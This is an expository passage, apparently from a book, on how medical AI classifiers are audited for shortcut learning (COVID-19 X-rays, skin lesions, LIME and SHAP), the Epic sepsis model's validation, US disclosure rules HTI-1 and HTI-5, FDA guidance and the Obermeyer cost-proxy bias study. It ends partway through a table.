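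A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not why. If the shoulders are highlighted, the model may be responding to their position, their brightness or something in the bone. DeGrave and colleagues therefore treated the maps as suggestions and tested them by editing X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. The log-odds for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of almost 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log-odds by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's log-odds by as much.

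They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. This raised the log-odds by about 6.5, although the patient hadn't changed.

In another experiment, the researchers looked for cues that heat maps might miss. They trained a pair of networks, one to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the other to do the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably labeled the altered images as their new class, so the changes must have covered most of what the classifiers used.

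The models were built to detect COVID-19, but much of what they had learned was how to recognise the source of an image. A doctor who knew they were built to detect COVID-19 would still have misunderstood what a high score meant.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

External validation revealed the drop in performance without heat maps, but it could not detect a shortcut that works in both datasets. In both, men made up a larger share of the positive patients than of the negative ones. When DeGrave retrained the networks to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on either dataset. A COVID-19 model could therefore use sex as a cue and keep its score at the new hospital. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. That seems likely, but they did not measure how much of the remaining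 performance depended on shared shortcuts.

The team cropped the X-rays to remove the lettering, a known shortcut, but the retrained models did no better on outside images, probably because many other cues could take the lettering's place. Caruana and colleagues had warned of the same problem with deleting asthma from the pneumonia data.

Better data helped. DeGrave built a third dataset in which positive and negative X-rays came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish set, but the AUC on outside data rose from 0.70 to 0.80, close to the 0.79 on test images from the same dataset. The heat maps shifted towards the lungs in 19 of 21 randomly chosen X-rays. In one of the other two, the model had started to respond to a gas bubble in the stomach.

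*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to search data for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Its "detectives" are networks that respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If one of them can tell positive from negative X-rays better than chance, that property is a possible shortcut. Tests with these detectives identified sharpness and contrast as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found no shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method is limited because somebody has to think of a property before building a detective for it.

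### LIME and SHAP

Expected Gradients needs access to the network's internal calculations. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, so it works with any black box. For an image, the software goes through these steps:

1. It divides the image into patches.
2. It makes many copies with different patches hidden, for example by painting them grey.
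3. It runs the black box on every copy.
4. It fits a simple additive model to the results, with one weight per patch, and counts copies more heavily if they resemble the original.

The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. Suppose an invented X-ray has only two patches that matter, a lung and a side marker:

| Visible patches | Black box's log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Lung only | 1 |
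| Marker only | 4 |
| Both | 6 |

If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting weights are 4.5 for the marker and 1.5 for the lung. If the copy with both patches hidden is ignored, the weights are 5 and 2. The black box and the patient are the same in both cases, and only a setting in the explaining software has changed.

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, divides the output among the inputs by a fixed rule. Each patch's share is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the patches could be added. The marker adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the lung, so its share is 4.5. The lung adds 1 or 2, so its share is 1.5. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, here 6 − 0. With 50 patches there are over a million billion combinations, so the software normally estimates the shares from a sample of them.

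Both methods would show that this model depends heavily on the marker, but not what about the marker matters. The single figure for the lung also doesn't show that the lung adds twice as much when the marker is visible. An X-ray with grey squares on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may show little about how the model handles real X-rays.

Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanations, class LIME and SHAP as local because each result concerns one case. To learn how a model behaves in general, someone has to collect many results and look for what they have in common.

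### Skin lesions in two versions

Highlighting patches of an image is a poor way to explain how a classifier judges skin lesions. A dermatologist may notice that a mole is dark, has several colours and contains an irregular network of pigment, all in the same spot. A heat map would highlight the mole without distinguishing these features. It also could not single out the lighting, which affects the whole photograph.

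For this reason DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used *counterfactual images*, which are altered versions of a real picture that look realistic but get a different prediction. For each photograph, they produced one version that the classifier rated benign and another that it rated malignant. Any difference between the two versions was a candidate factor.

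A generator network made the alterations. It was trained to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs, to get a chosen score from the classifier, and to make changes that it could undo to recover roughly the original picture. An earlier version of the technique compared the altered images only with real images that had received the chosen score, which could encourage the generator to copy features that were common in those images but made no difference to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the altered images with all real images.

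The audit covered five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduced a famous academic model that its creators had said performed at the level of dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 was an academic model whose later version was approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were phone apps. SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition. The task was to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs that were not in any of their training data.

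The researchers generated image pairs from 100 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, and from 92 ordinary photographs. Two dermatologists independently described the differences in each pair without knowing which image the classifier had rated malignant or which classifier was involved. At first they wrote in their own words, and later they could also choose from a list based on those answers. The main findings were:

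| Factor | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for three classifiers on dermatoscope images | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Sound |
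| Brown spots on nearby skin | Varied by classifier | Debatable; may reflect sun damage |
| Hair on nearby skin | Usually more benign on dermatoscope images | Doubtful; may hint at the body part |
| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | Unsound; reflects lighting or camera |
| Darker nearby skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Unsound, and a risk for patients with dark skin |

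The classifiers had learned to use many features that matter in dermatology, along with several that they should have ignored. Lesion darkness was the most common difference for all five classifiers.

DeGrave and colleagues could test one of the doubtful factors, colour, directly because software can change it without altering anything else in an image. They tinted all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection and recorded how the predictions changed. The results matched the dermatologists' descriptions. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, enough to lower a lesion's score from 0.60 to below a threshold of 0.50. A different lamp or phone camera might have a similar effect.

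The finding about dark skin is harder to interpret because the generator's images may have mixed skin tone with shadow or exposure, and the audit couldn't separate them. SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin, responded most strongly to darker surroundings. A response to any of these factors would be worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

Relying on sound factors did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. Scanoma wrongly called one benign lesion malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would also have biopsied it. It wrongly called another malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent lines. A doctor could not have distinguished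 these two kinds of mistake from the score alone.

The method can also miss factors, because dermatologists can describe only what they can see and name. DeGrave points out that networks can infer a patient's race from X-rays and sex from photographs of the retina, and that researchers still can't fully explain how. A skin classifier may use similar cues that neither dermatologist noticed. The frequency of a difference also doesn't measure how strongly it affects the score, since a subtle change can have a large effect.

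### The charge of false understanding

Neither audit gave a doctor an explanation to use with a patient. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object to selling explanations for that purpose. The algorithm that produces a post hoc explanation learns to imitate the black box's outputs, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the prediction. The doctor is left with what they call "ersatz understanding", a feeling of having understood. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a neat explanation can make people overconfident.

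Even Hatherley and colleagues report a study that strongly supports this charge, in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. An explanation that looks equally sensible whether or not the model has learned anything can't be evidence that the model has learned the right thing.

The chest X-ray audit supports the same conclusion. Other teams working on COVID-19 had each published one to three heat maps and reported no shortcuts. Some of DeGrave's heat maps highlighted the lungs, even though the model also depended on lettering in the images. A doctor who saw one of those maps would have been falsely reassured.

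Rudin (2018) argues more generally, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the black box, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere. She also objects that heat maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

Her dilemma is less damaging than it sounds, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The statement "Swapping the marker raised this X-ray's predicted probability to 50%" is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. But somebody needs to check the part that the explanation does cover, and a doctor looking at a heat map usually has no way to do that.

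The critics disagree about the remedy. Rudin wants developers to build glass-box models. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she has proposed banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless whoever deploys one can prove that no glass-box model is about as accurate. Babic and colleagues think this would mean giving up deep learning and its benefits. They want glass-box models where fairness is at stake, such as in deciding who gets a scarce dialysis machine, and otherwise want regulators to rely more on clinical trials. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend rigorous internal and external validation and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use.

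DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for deployment, because validation can miss shortcuts that two hospitals share. They have good evidence that validation can miss these shortcuts, but it supports requiring an audit before a model goes into use, which can be done without giving doctors heat maps.

### Why auditors can use what doctors cannot

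Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers, who may use several approximations of a black box to come up with hypotheses and test them. In the X-ray audit, for example, the team hypothesized from the heat maps that lettering mattered, and the swap confirmed it. If a map had been misleading, the swap would have had no effect and the team would have lost little time. A doctor deciding about one patient has only one image, little time and no control group with which to test a map this way.

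Practice seems to reflect this difference, as a survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. Research on explanations for doctors has been less careful. *INTRPRT* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 68 studies of transparent AI for medical images. Only three tested the explanations on their intended users, and none began by finding out what those users needed. Thirty studies specified who the users were, and all of them named clinicians, never patients.

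Hatherley and colleagues still see value in using post hoc explanations in clinical practice. They argue that a simplified picture can be useful even if it is literally false, as many scientific models are. They cite one study in which heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy and another in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. Whether an explanation helps people make such predictions is a fair test, and it is the one Zerilli proposed. A heat map centred on the lungs would fail this test for the COVID-19 models, because nobody who saw it would predict that changing the lettering could alter the result.

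Auditing a classifier this way takes time and requires the model's weights. Each of the ten skin-image generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. Each dermatologist needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours for the full set. The researchers extracted the two phone apps' weights from the installation files, but the developers of other prominent systems refused to share theirs, so those systems went unaudited.

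### Named concepts, newer generators and foundation models

Some methods try to explain a network in medical terms. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts with example images that show a concept, such as several colours in a mole, and others that don't. It finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups, then measures how the output changes along that direction. This describes the model's behaviour across many patients, which a single heat map can't do. But TCAV assumes that one direction represents the concept well, and DeGrave left it out of his audits because he doubted that assumption.

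In a concept bottleneck model, one network is built to score named concepts such as asymmetry and colour, and a simple formula turns those scores into a diagnosis. A dermatologist could read the formula as they would read the invented death-risk score, and could correct a concept that the network had scored wrongly. But the network is still a black box and could base its asymmetry score on a shadow. As of 2024, DeGrave had not seen such models in clinical use.

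Counterfactual images have become much more realistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, with a classifier steering each step. Eye specialists could hardly tell its altered retinal images from real ones. The paper suggests showing patients with diabetes how their own retina might look after good or poor blood sugar control. A counterfactual image shows what would change the classifier's score, and using it to predict changes in a patient's eye would require separate evidence that the eye would change in the same way.

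A realistic image can also hide an unfaithful explanation. A generator that has learned what disease looks like could add convincing signs of disease to an image even if the classifier mainly responds to the lighting. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) therefore asks for counterfactuals that are both physiologically plausible and faithful to the original model. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, describes a system that adds disease patterns to brain MRI scans or removes them, and its changes correlated closely with the known disease patterns. The survey also covers a method that feeds counterfactual maps back into training to improve the classifier.

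The classifiers in both of DeGrave's audits are now old. Many newer systems are built by taking a foundation model, a large network trained on broad collections of data, and adapting it to particular tasks. According to HCPLive (2026), Anriot and colleagues found that such systems may match clinicians with three to ten years' experience at diagnosing skin conditions, though none outperformed dermatologists with more than ten. Those results concern accuracy, so a dermatologist can't tell from them whether the newer systems still respond to a pink tint or to dark skin around a mole.

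A hospital could run its own test for the tint's effect, because it would need only altered photographs and the system's answers to them. Generating counterfactuals like DeGrave's would also require the system's weights, which a company can still decline to provide.

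## The Epic sepsis alert and the US rule on disclosing such tools

Epic Systems sells electronic health-record software to many US hospitals. It built the Epic Sepsis Model into that software to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Patients with sepsis do better if they get antibiotics early, so a reliable warning before doctors suspect sepsis would be valuable. Hundreds of hospitals had the model before independent researchers published a large test of it.

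### A simple formula behind a login

The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a model trained in a way that also keeps its weights small. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Every 15 minutes it calculated a new score from the patient's age, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests, and the drugs and procedures staff had ordered.

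A person can read a formula like this, so the main obstacle to understanding it was secrecy. Epic did not publish the weights. When critics complained, the company answered that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that its customer website had information on training and accuracy. This information did not reach outside researchers, and a doctor on the ward normally saw the score without the formula.

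Hospitals may also have learned less than Epic's answer suggests. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes an inquiry, begun in 2022, into how the state's hospitals used commercial decision tools. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated the details as proprietary. The inquiry covered many companies, so it is evidence about the market and not specifically about Epic.

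### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from clinical criteria for infection and failing organs, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

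The researchers also counted the alerts that the hospital would get at a score of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

At that threshold the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if each patient triggered only one alert.

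The alert raised seven false alarms for each case it caught, which might be acceptable for a disease this deadly. But doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught, so staff would have responded to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment it could have sped up.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals do before turning the model on, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag many patients. The objection has some force against the alert counts but none against the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. At a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

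### When a doctor's order is a factor

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably came from what the model was trained to predict. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher on the Michigan team, told *The Verge* in 2021 that Epic had defined sepsis by when a doctor would bill for treating it, which may be well after the first symptoms. The model's factors included orders for antibiotics, so it was learning, at least in part, to predict doctors' actions from steps they had already taken.

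Suppose a hospital's alert fires when a patient's predicted risk of sepsis reaches 10% (the figures here are invented). At 9:00 a patient's log-odds of sepsis are −3.5, which is a risk of 3%. At 10:00 her doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The order adds 2.0 to the log-odds, which raises her predicted risk to 18%, and the alert fires at 10:15. At noon her blood tests meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with the criteria will record a success with nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor learned nothing from the alert.

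In the pneumonia records, treatment distorted the model because the data had no factor for it. Epic's sepsis model did include treatment as a factor, which made its accuracy look more useful than it was. A doctor would need only a list of the factors to notice this, not heat maps or counterfactual images.

Removing antibiotic orders from the model would solve only part of the problem. Doctors often order a blood lactate test because they already suspect sepsis, so even the presence of a lactate result is evidence of their suspicion. Whether orders are an acceptable factor depends on whom the alert is for. A specialist sepsis team that covers a whole hospital may not know what each ward doctor has ordered, so an alert that brings together the ward doctors' suspicions could help the team.

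Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on clinicians' suspicions. Across about 77,000 stays at Michigan, the model ranked patients correctly about 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the entire stay, but 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded every score after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, the model did little or no better than guessing.

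All three results describe the same model at the same hospital. Anyone who reads an AUC for a sepsis alert needs to know at what point in a patient's stay the evaluators stopped counting the alert's predictions.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model. Casey Ross reported in *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*, in the health news outlet STAT, that the company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Epic also changed the model's target to a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders as a factor. Critics had complained about both the earlier target and the reliance on antibiotic orders.

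The Michigan figures describe the first version and cannot be applied to the new one. Local training also makes the new version harder to judge from outside, because two hospitals using the same product may have different weights. A good result at one is weaker evidence about the other than it would be if both used a single fixed formula. A small hospital may also have too few sepsis cases to train the model well or test it precisely. Each hospital therefore needs its own test, preferably one that counts only predictions made before its doctors suspect sepsis.

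### Thirty-one items on a label

In December 2023 the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised HTI-1, a rule that gave users of such tools a right to basic information. ONC certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but ONC's parent health department, HHS (2023), reported that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals. HHS said the rule would let clinicians assess algorithms for fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety.

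Developers had to have the information in place by the end of 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They had to write it in plain language and make it available on the screen or through a link. The rule called the items *source attributes*, though many people call the whole set a model card or nutrition label. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) reproduces the regulation, which lists 31 attributes for predictive tools in nine groups:

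| Group | Attributes | What they mainly disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Developer; funding source; the value the tool produces; whether that is a prediction, recommendation or something else | Goal |
| Purpose (4) | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in the decision | Goal |
| Cautions (2) | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations | Goal and performance |
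| Development and inputs (4) | Use of certain personal and social facts as inputs | Factors |
| | Who was in the training data; how representative they were; how relevant the data are to the place of use | Training data |
| Fairness (2) | Approach to making the output fair; approach to reducing bias | Goal |
| External validation (4) | Where the outside test took place; who ran it; which patients it covered; how it worked | Performance |
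| Measured performance (5) | Validity and fairness on the developer's own data; the same on outside data; studies of effects on patients | Performance |
| Maintenance (4) | How the developer monitors validity and fairness; results for both on local data | Performance |
| Updates (2) | How often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems | Performance |

Fifteen of the items concern performance. Only one is directly about factors, and it is limited to race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, date of birth, social circumstances and the results of health assessments. It does not cover antibiotic orders, and the developer did not have to disclose the weights.

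The goal items also had gaps. Developers had to describe the model's output, but the list had no separate entry for the threshold or for how they defined the target. On a card for its first model, Epic could have truthfully written that the model predicts sepsis in adult inpatients and still left out the billing-based definition and the antibiotic orders. The 31 items were a minimum, so a conscientious company could have added both.

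The performance items would have been more useful. The regulation let a developer state that no information was available on outside tests or local results. Even from that statement, a hospital committee considering the sepsis model in 2019 could have seen that nobody independent had tested it.

The rule also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. It made information available to the software's users but did not require them to pass any of it on to patients.

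### Why the government withdrew the label

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would drop both the source attributes and the risk-management requirement. In the Federal Register (2025), ONC explained that President Trump had revoked the executive orders it had cited in HTI-1 and had ordered agencies to undo policies that could hold back American AI. ONC also made several arguments that don't depend on presidential orders.

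ONC's main reason was that hardly anyone used the information. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use it while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one attribute since early 2025. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals choose tools.

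In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now wrote that the expected benefits were not appearing.

Developers had also complained that the requirements were burdensome and slowed innovation, and that the rule applied to them but not to the many other technology companies selling health AI. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat similar products alike.

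Some of this evidence is weak. A year is a short time to judge a ten-year forecast, and hospitals seldom publish which screens their staff open. Two of ONC's arguments also relied on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to do the work. The letter could still be right, since it is quite believable that a doctor on a night shift never looked at a description of training data.

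ONC released the final version on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the revised criterion on decision support no longer requires developers to display source attributes or submit to audits of how they manage a tool's risks. The $1.55 billion is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, and only part of it comes from dropping the label requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives the rule's general aims as reducing the burden on developers, giving them and health providers more flexibility, and supporting innovation. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026.

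The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule, noting that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. But according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of those who commented on the label opposed removing it. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement, reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for other federal rules.

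### Who the label was for

Some commenters argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind. Hospitals have committees that decide which tools to buy, and staff who check whether those tools remain safe. These people can spend an afternoon on a model card and later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's results. A doctor who never opens the card may still benefit if such a committee has read it.

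Some evidence suggests that hospitals used the cards this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, requires the source attributes as a document for any clinical AI tool that a hospital brings in. Under the guide, a hospital that builds its own readmission model inside certified software counts as a developer and must be able to supply all 31 items itself. The guide also says the rule led several major centres to adopt the model card as their format.

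The California Department of Justice wrote to the government in February 2026 to oppose the change. Providers had told its investigators that they needed understandable information from vendors. It also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered the coalition's survey rated transparency as important, and 36 health systems were using its model cards.

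This shows that hospitals wanted the information, but not that it changed what they did. California's letter names no hospital that rejected or altered a tool because of its card. The coalition's cards show demand, but a supporter of HTI-5 could reply that they also show hospitals and vendors were able to arrange disclosure without being forced to.

California's most concrete argument concerns a separate federal law, which forbids health providers to discriminate and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. The label's one item about factors gave hospitals much of that information. After December 28, hospitals will still have this duty but will have to get the information from vendors by other means.

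California argued that if a card is hard to use, the government should improve it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed one such improvement. Developers would publish the attributes in a machine-readable form, with a record of each version, so that hospital committees, insurers and accrediting bodies could check them continuously, because clinical AI may fail gradually, over months, as patients and models change. This would have addressed ONC's complaint about busy clinicians, since no clinician would need to open anything, but not the complaint about unequal treatment of companies.

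A hospital's contract will matter more from now on. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again at every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital that depends on one software company has much less bargaining power and is less likely to employ someone who can run a test like Michigan's.

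### The FDA's test of independent review

ONC left the safety of these algorithms partly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. Software that counts as a device may need FDA review before a company can sell it. But the 2016 law that Yoon and colleagues discussed exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings;
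- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to health professionals;
- it is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Because of the last condition, explaining its software can help a company avoid device regulation. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, describes what a company should provide to meet this condition. The software or its labelling should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the medical information it uses. It should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how they validated it. It should also tell the clinician when any of the patient's data is missing or unexpected.

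The FDA's description goes further on factors than ONC's label did. To meet it, a sepsis tool would have to list medication orders among its inputs, and a doctor could then see that her own prescription had helped raise the score.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed a different part of it. Previously, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options did not qualify for the exemption. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The independent-review condition is in the law, so the FDA cannot remove it by changing its guidance.

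Sepsis alerts do not fit the exemption well. The 2022 version of the guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device. The FDA reasoned that people tend to over-rely on software in an emergency, when they have little time to consider anything else. By then, Epic's alert had already spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision tools inside health records remain outside FDA review.

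The two agencies' positions are also hard to reconcile. ONC withdrew its label partly because most clinicians lack the time or training to use such information. If that is right, the review that justifies the FDA's exemption will seldom happen. The law requires only that the software be *intended* to make review possible, so a company can comply even if nobody reads the information it provides. A committee could review the information, but the exemption is based on review by the professional who receives the recommendation.

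### Explaining the people behind a tool

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, give a reason to value this kind of information even if it never reaches the bedside. They think both sides of the dispute over black boxes expect too much of technology. Post hoc explanations mostly help engineers, and a tool that is accurate in a laboratory may be less accurate in a clinic. Clinicians first need an *institutional explanation*, which describes the human decisions behind a tool and so gives them grounds for relying on it.

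Such an account covers the builders' goals, how clinicians took part in the design, and how the builders measured accuracy. It also covers how they look for bias and failures, and who is responsible for keeping the tool accurate after installation. Theunissen and Browning also include value judgements, because a clinician who doesn't know which values shaped a recommendation may overtreat patients or override their wishes.

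They support this with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's observation that patients accept a surgeon's consent form because they already trust medicine as an institution, with its long training, licensing boards and professional codes. The form does not create that trust. Similarly, an accuracy score or a heat map can reassure a doctor only if she has reason to trust the people who produced it.

Theunissen and Browning regard Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence as essential practice for developers, but complain that this evidence comes mostly from the laboratory. Grote discusses a diabetic eye-disease model that nurses found burdensome to use, which Theunissen and Browning blame on a gap between its designers and its users.

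The sepsis model fits their argument well. Epic's AUC of 0.76 or more was hard to interpret without knowing how the company had defined sepsis and which scores it had counted. Someone at Epic could have explained both decisions in a paragraph. Most items on ONC's label concerned purpose, testing and maintenance, so its content was close to an institutional explanation, but it left out the definition of the target.

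One of their own examples shows a limit of this idea. They suggest that a doctor can understand a melanoma classifier well enough if she knows that it relies on appearance, as dermatologists do, and that it was trained mainly on images of light skin. This would alert her to possible problems with dark-skinned patients, but not to the fact that a pink tint could lower DeepDerm's score. DeGrave and colleagues discovered that effect by experiment, and designers who don't know about such an effect can't explain it to doctors.

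An institutional explanation also comes from an institution with something to sell. California's letter mentions a healthcare AI company that settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over false claims to providers about its products. Theunissen and Browning ask for auditing procedures, but a company's description of its audits also needs checking. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's figures because their hospital had both the scores and the patients' records, and they published what they found.

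A doctor could learn from a truthful account of the alert that the hospital had tested it properly and why the hospital chose the threshold. But if a patient's score jumps ten minutes after she prescribes antibiotics, she still needs to see whether her prescription caused the jump.

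## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict when doctors would bill for sepsis, which is close to predicting the illness but not the same. The gap between target and purpose was larger in another widely used algorithm, which helped US health systems choose patients for care management. This service gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so health systems want them to go to the patients who need them most, but the algorithm ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost.

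*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the care-management algorithm's scores with patients' health. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

### How equal scores hid unequal illness

The study covered primary care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm's factors came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors whether their patients who scored above the 55th percentile would benefit from it.

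The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients' illnesses were less well controlled.

Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how much this affected selection. In a simulation, they replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with the sickest Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation was meant to measure the disparity, not to propose choosing patients by race.

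The disparity arose because cost depends on how much care people get as well as how ill they are. Too little care made serious illness look cheap, much as good care had made asthma look safe in the pneumonia records. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* mentions two likely reasons: obstacles to getting care and distrust of a health system with a history of abuse. In the Tuskegee study, for example, researchers deliberately left Black men with syphilis untreated.

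*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. If a hospital had checked the algorithm's accuracy separately for each group, using cost, the outcome it was trained on, it would have found nothing wrong.

Cost was a plausible thing to predict. Sicker people cost more to treat on average, insurers already record every payment, and many care-management programmes exist partly to save money. The problem arose when people treated predicted spending as a measure of need.

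### The same factors with a different target

Two models can use exactly the same factors and still rank patients differently. Suppose two invented models use only a patient's number of chronic conditions and number of clinic visits last year. One predicts next year's cost and the other predicts how many active conditions the patient will have next year:

cost = $1,000 × conditions + $600 × visits

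active conditions = 0.9 × conditions + 0.05 × visits

| Patient | Conditions | Visits | Predicted cost | Predicted active conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
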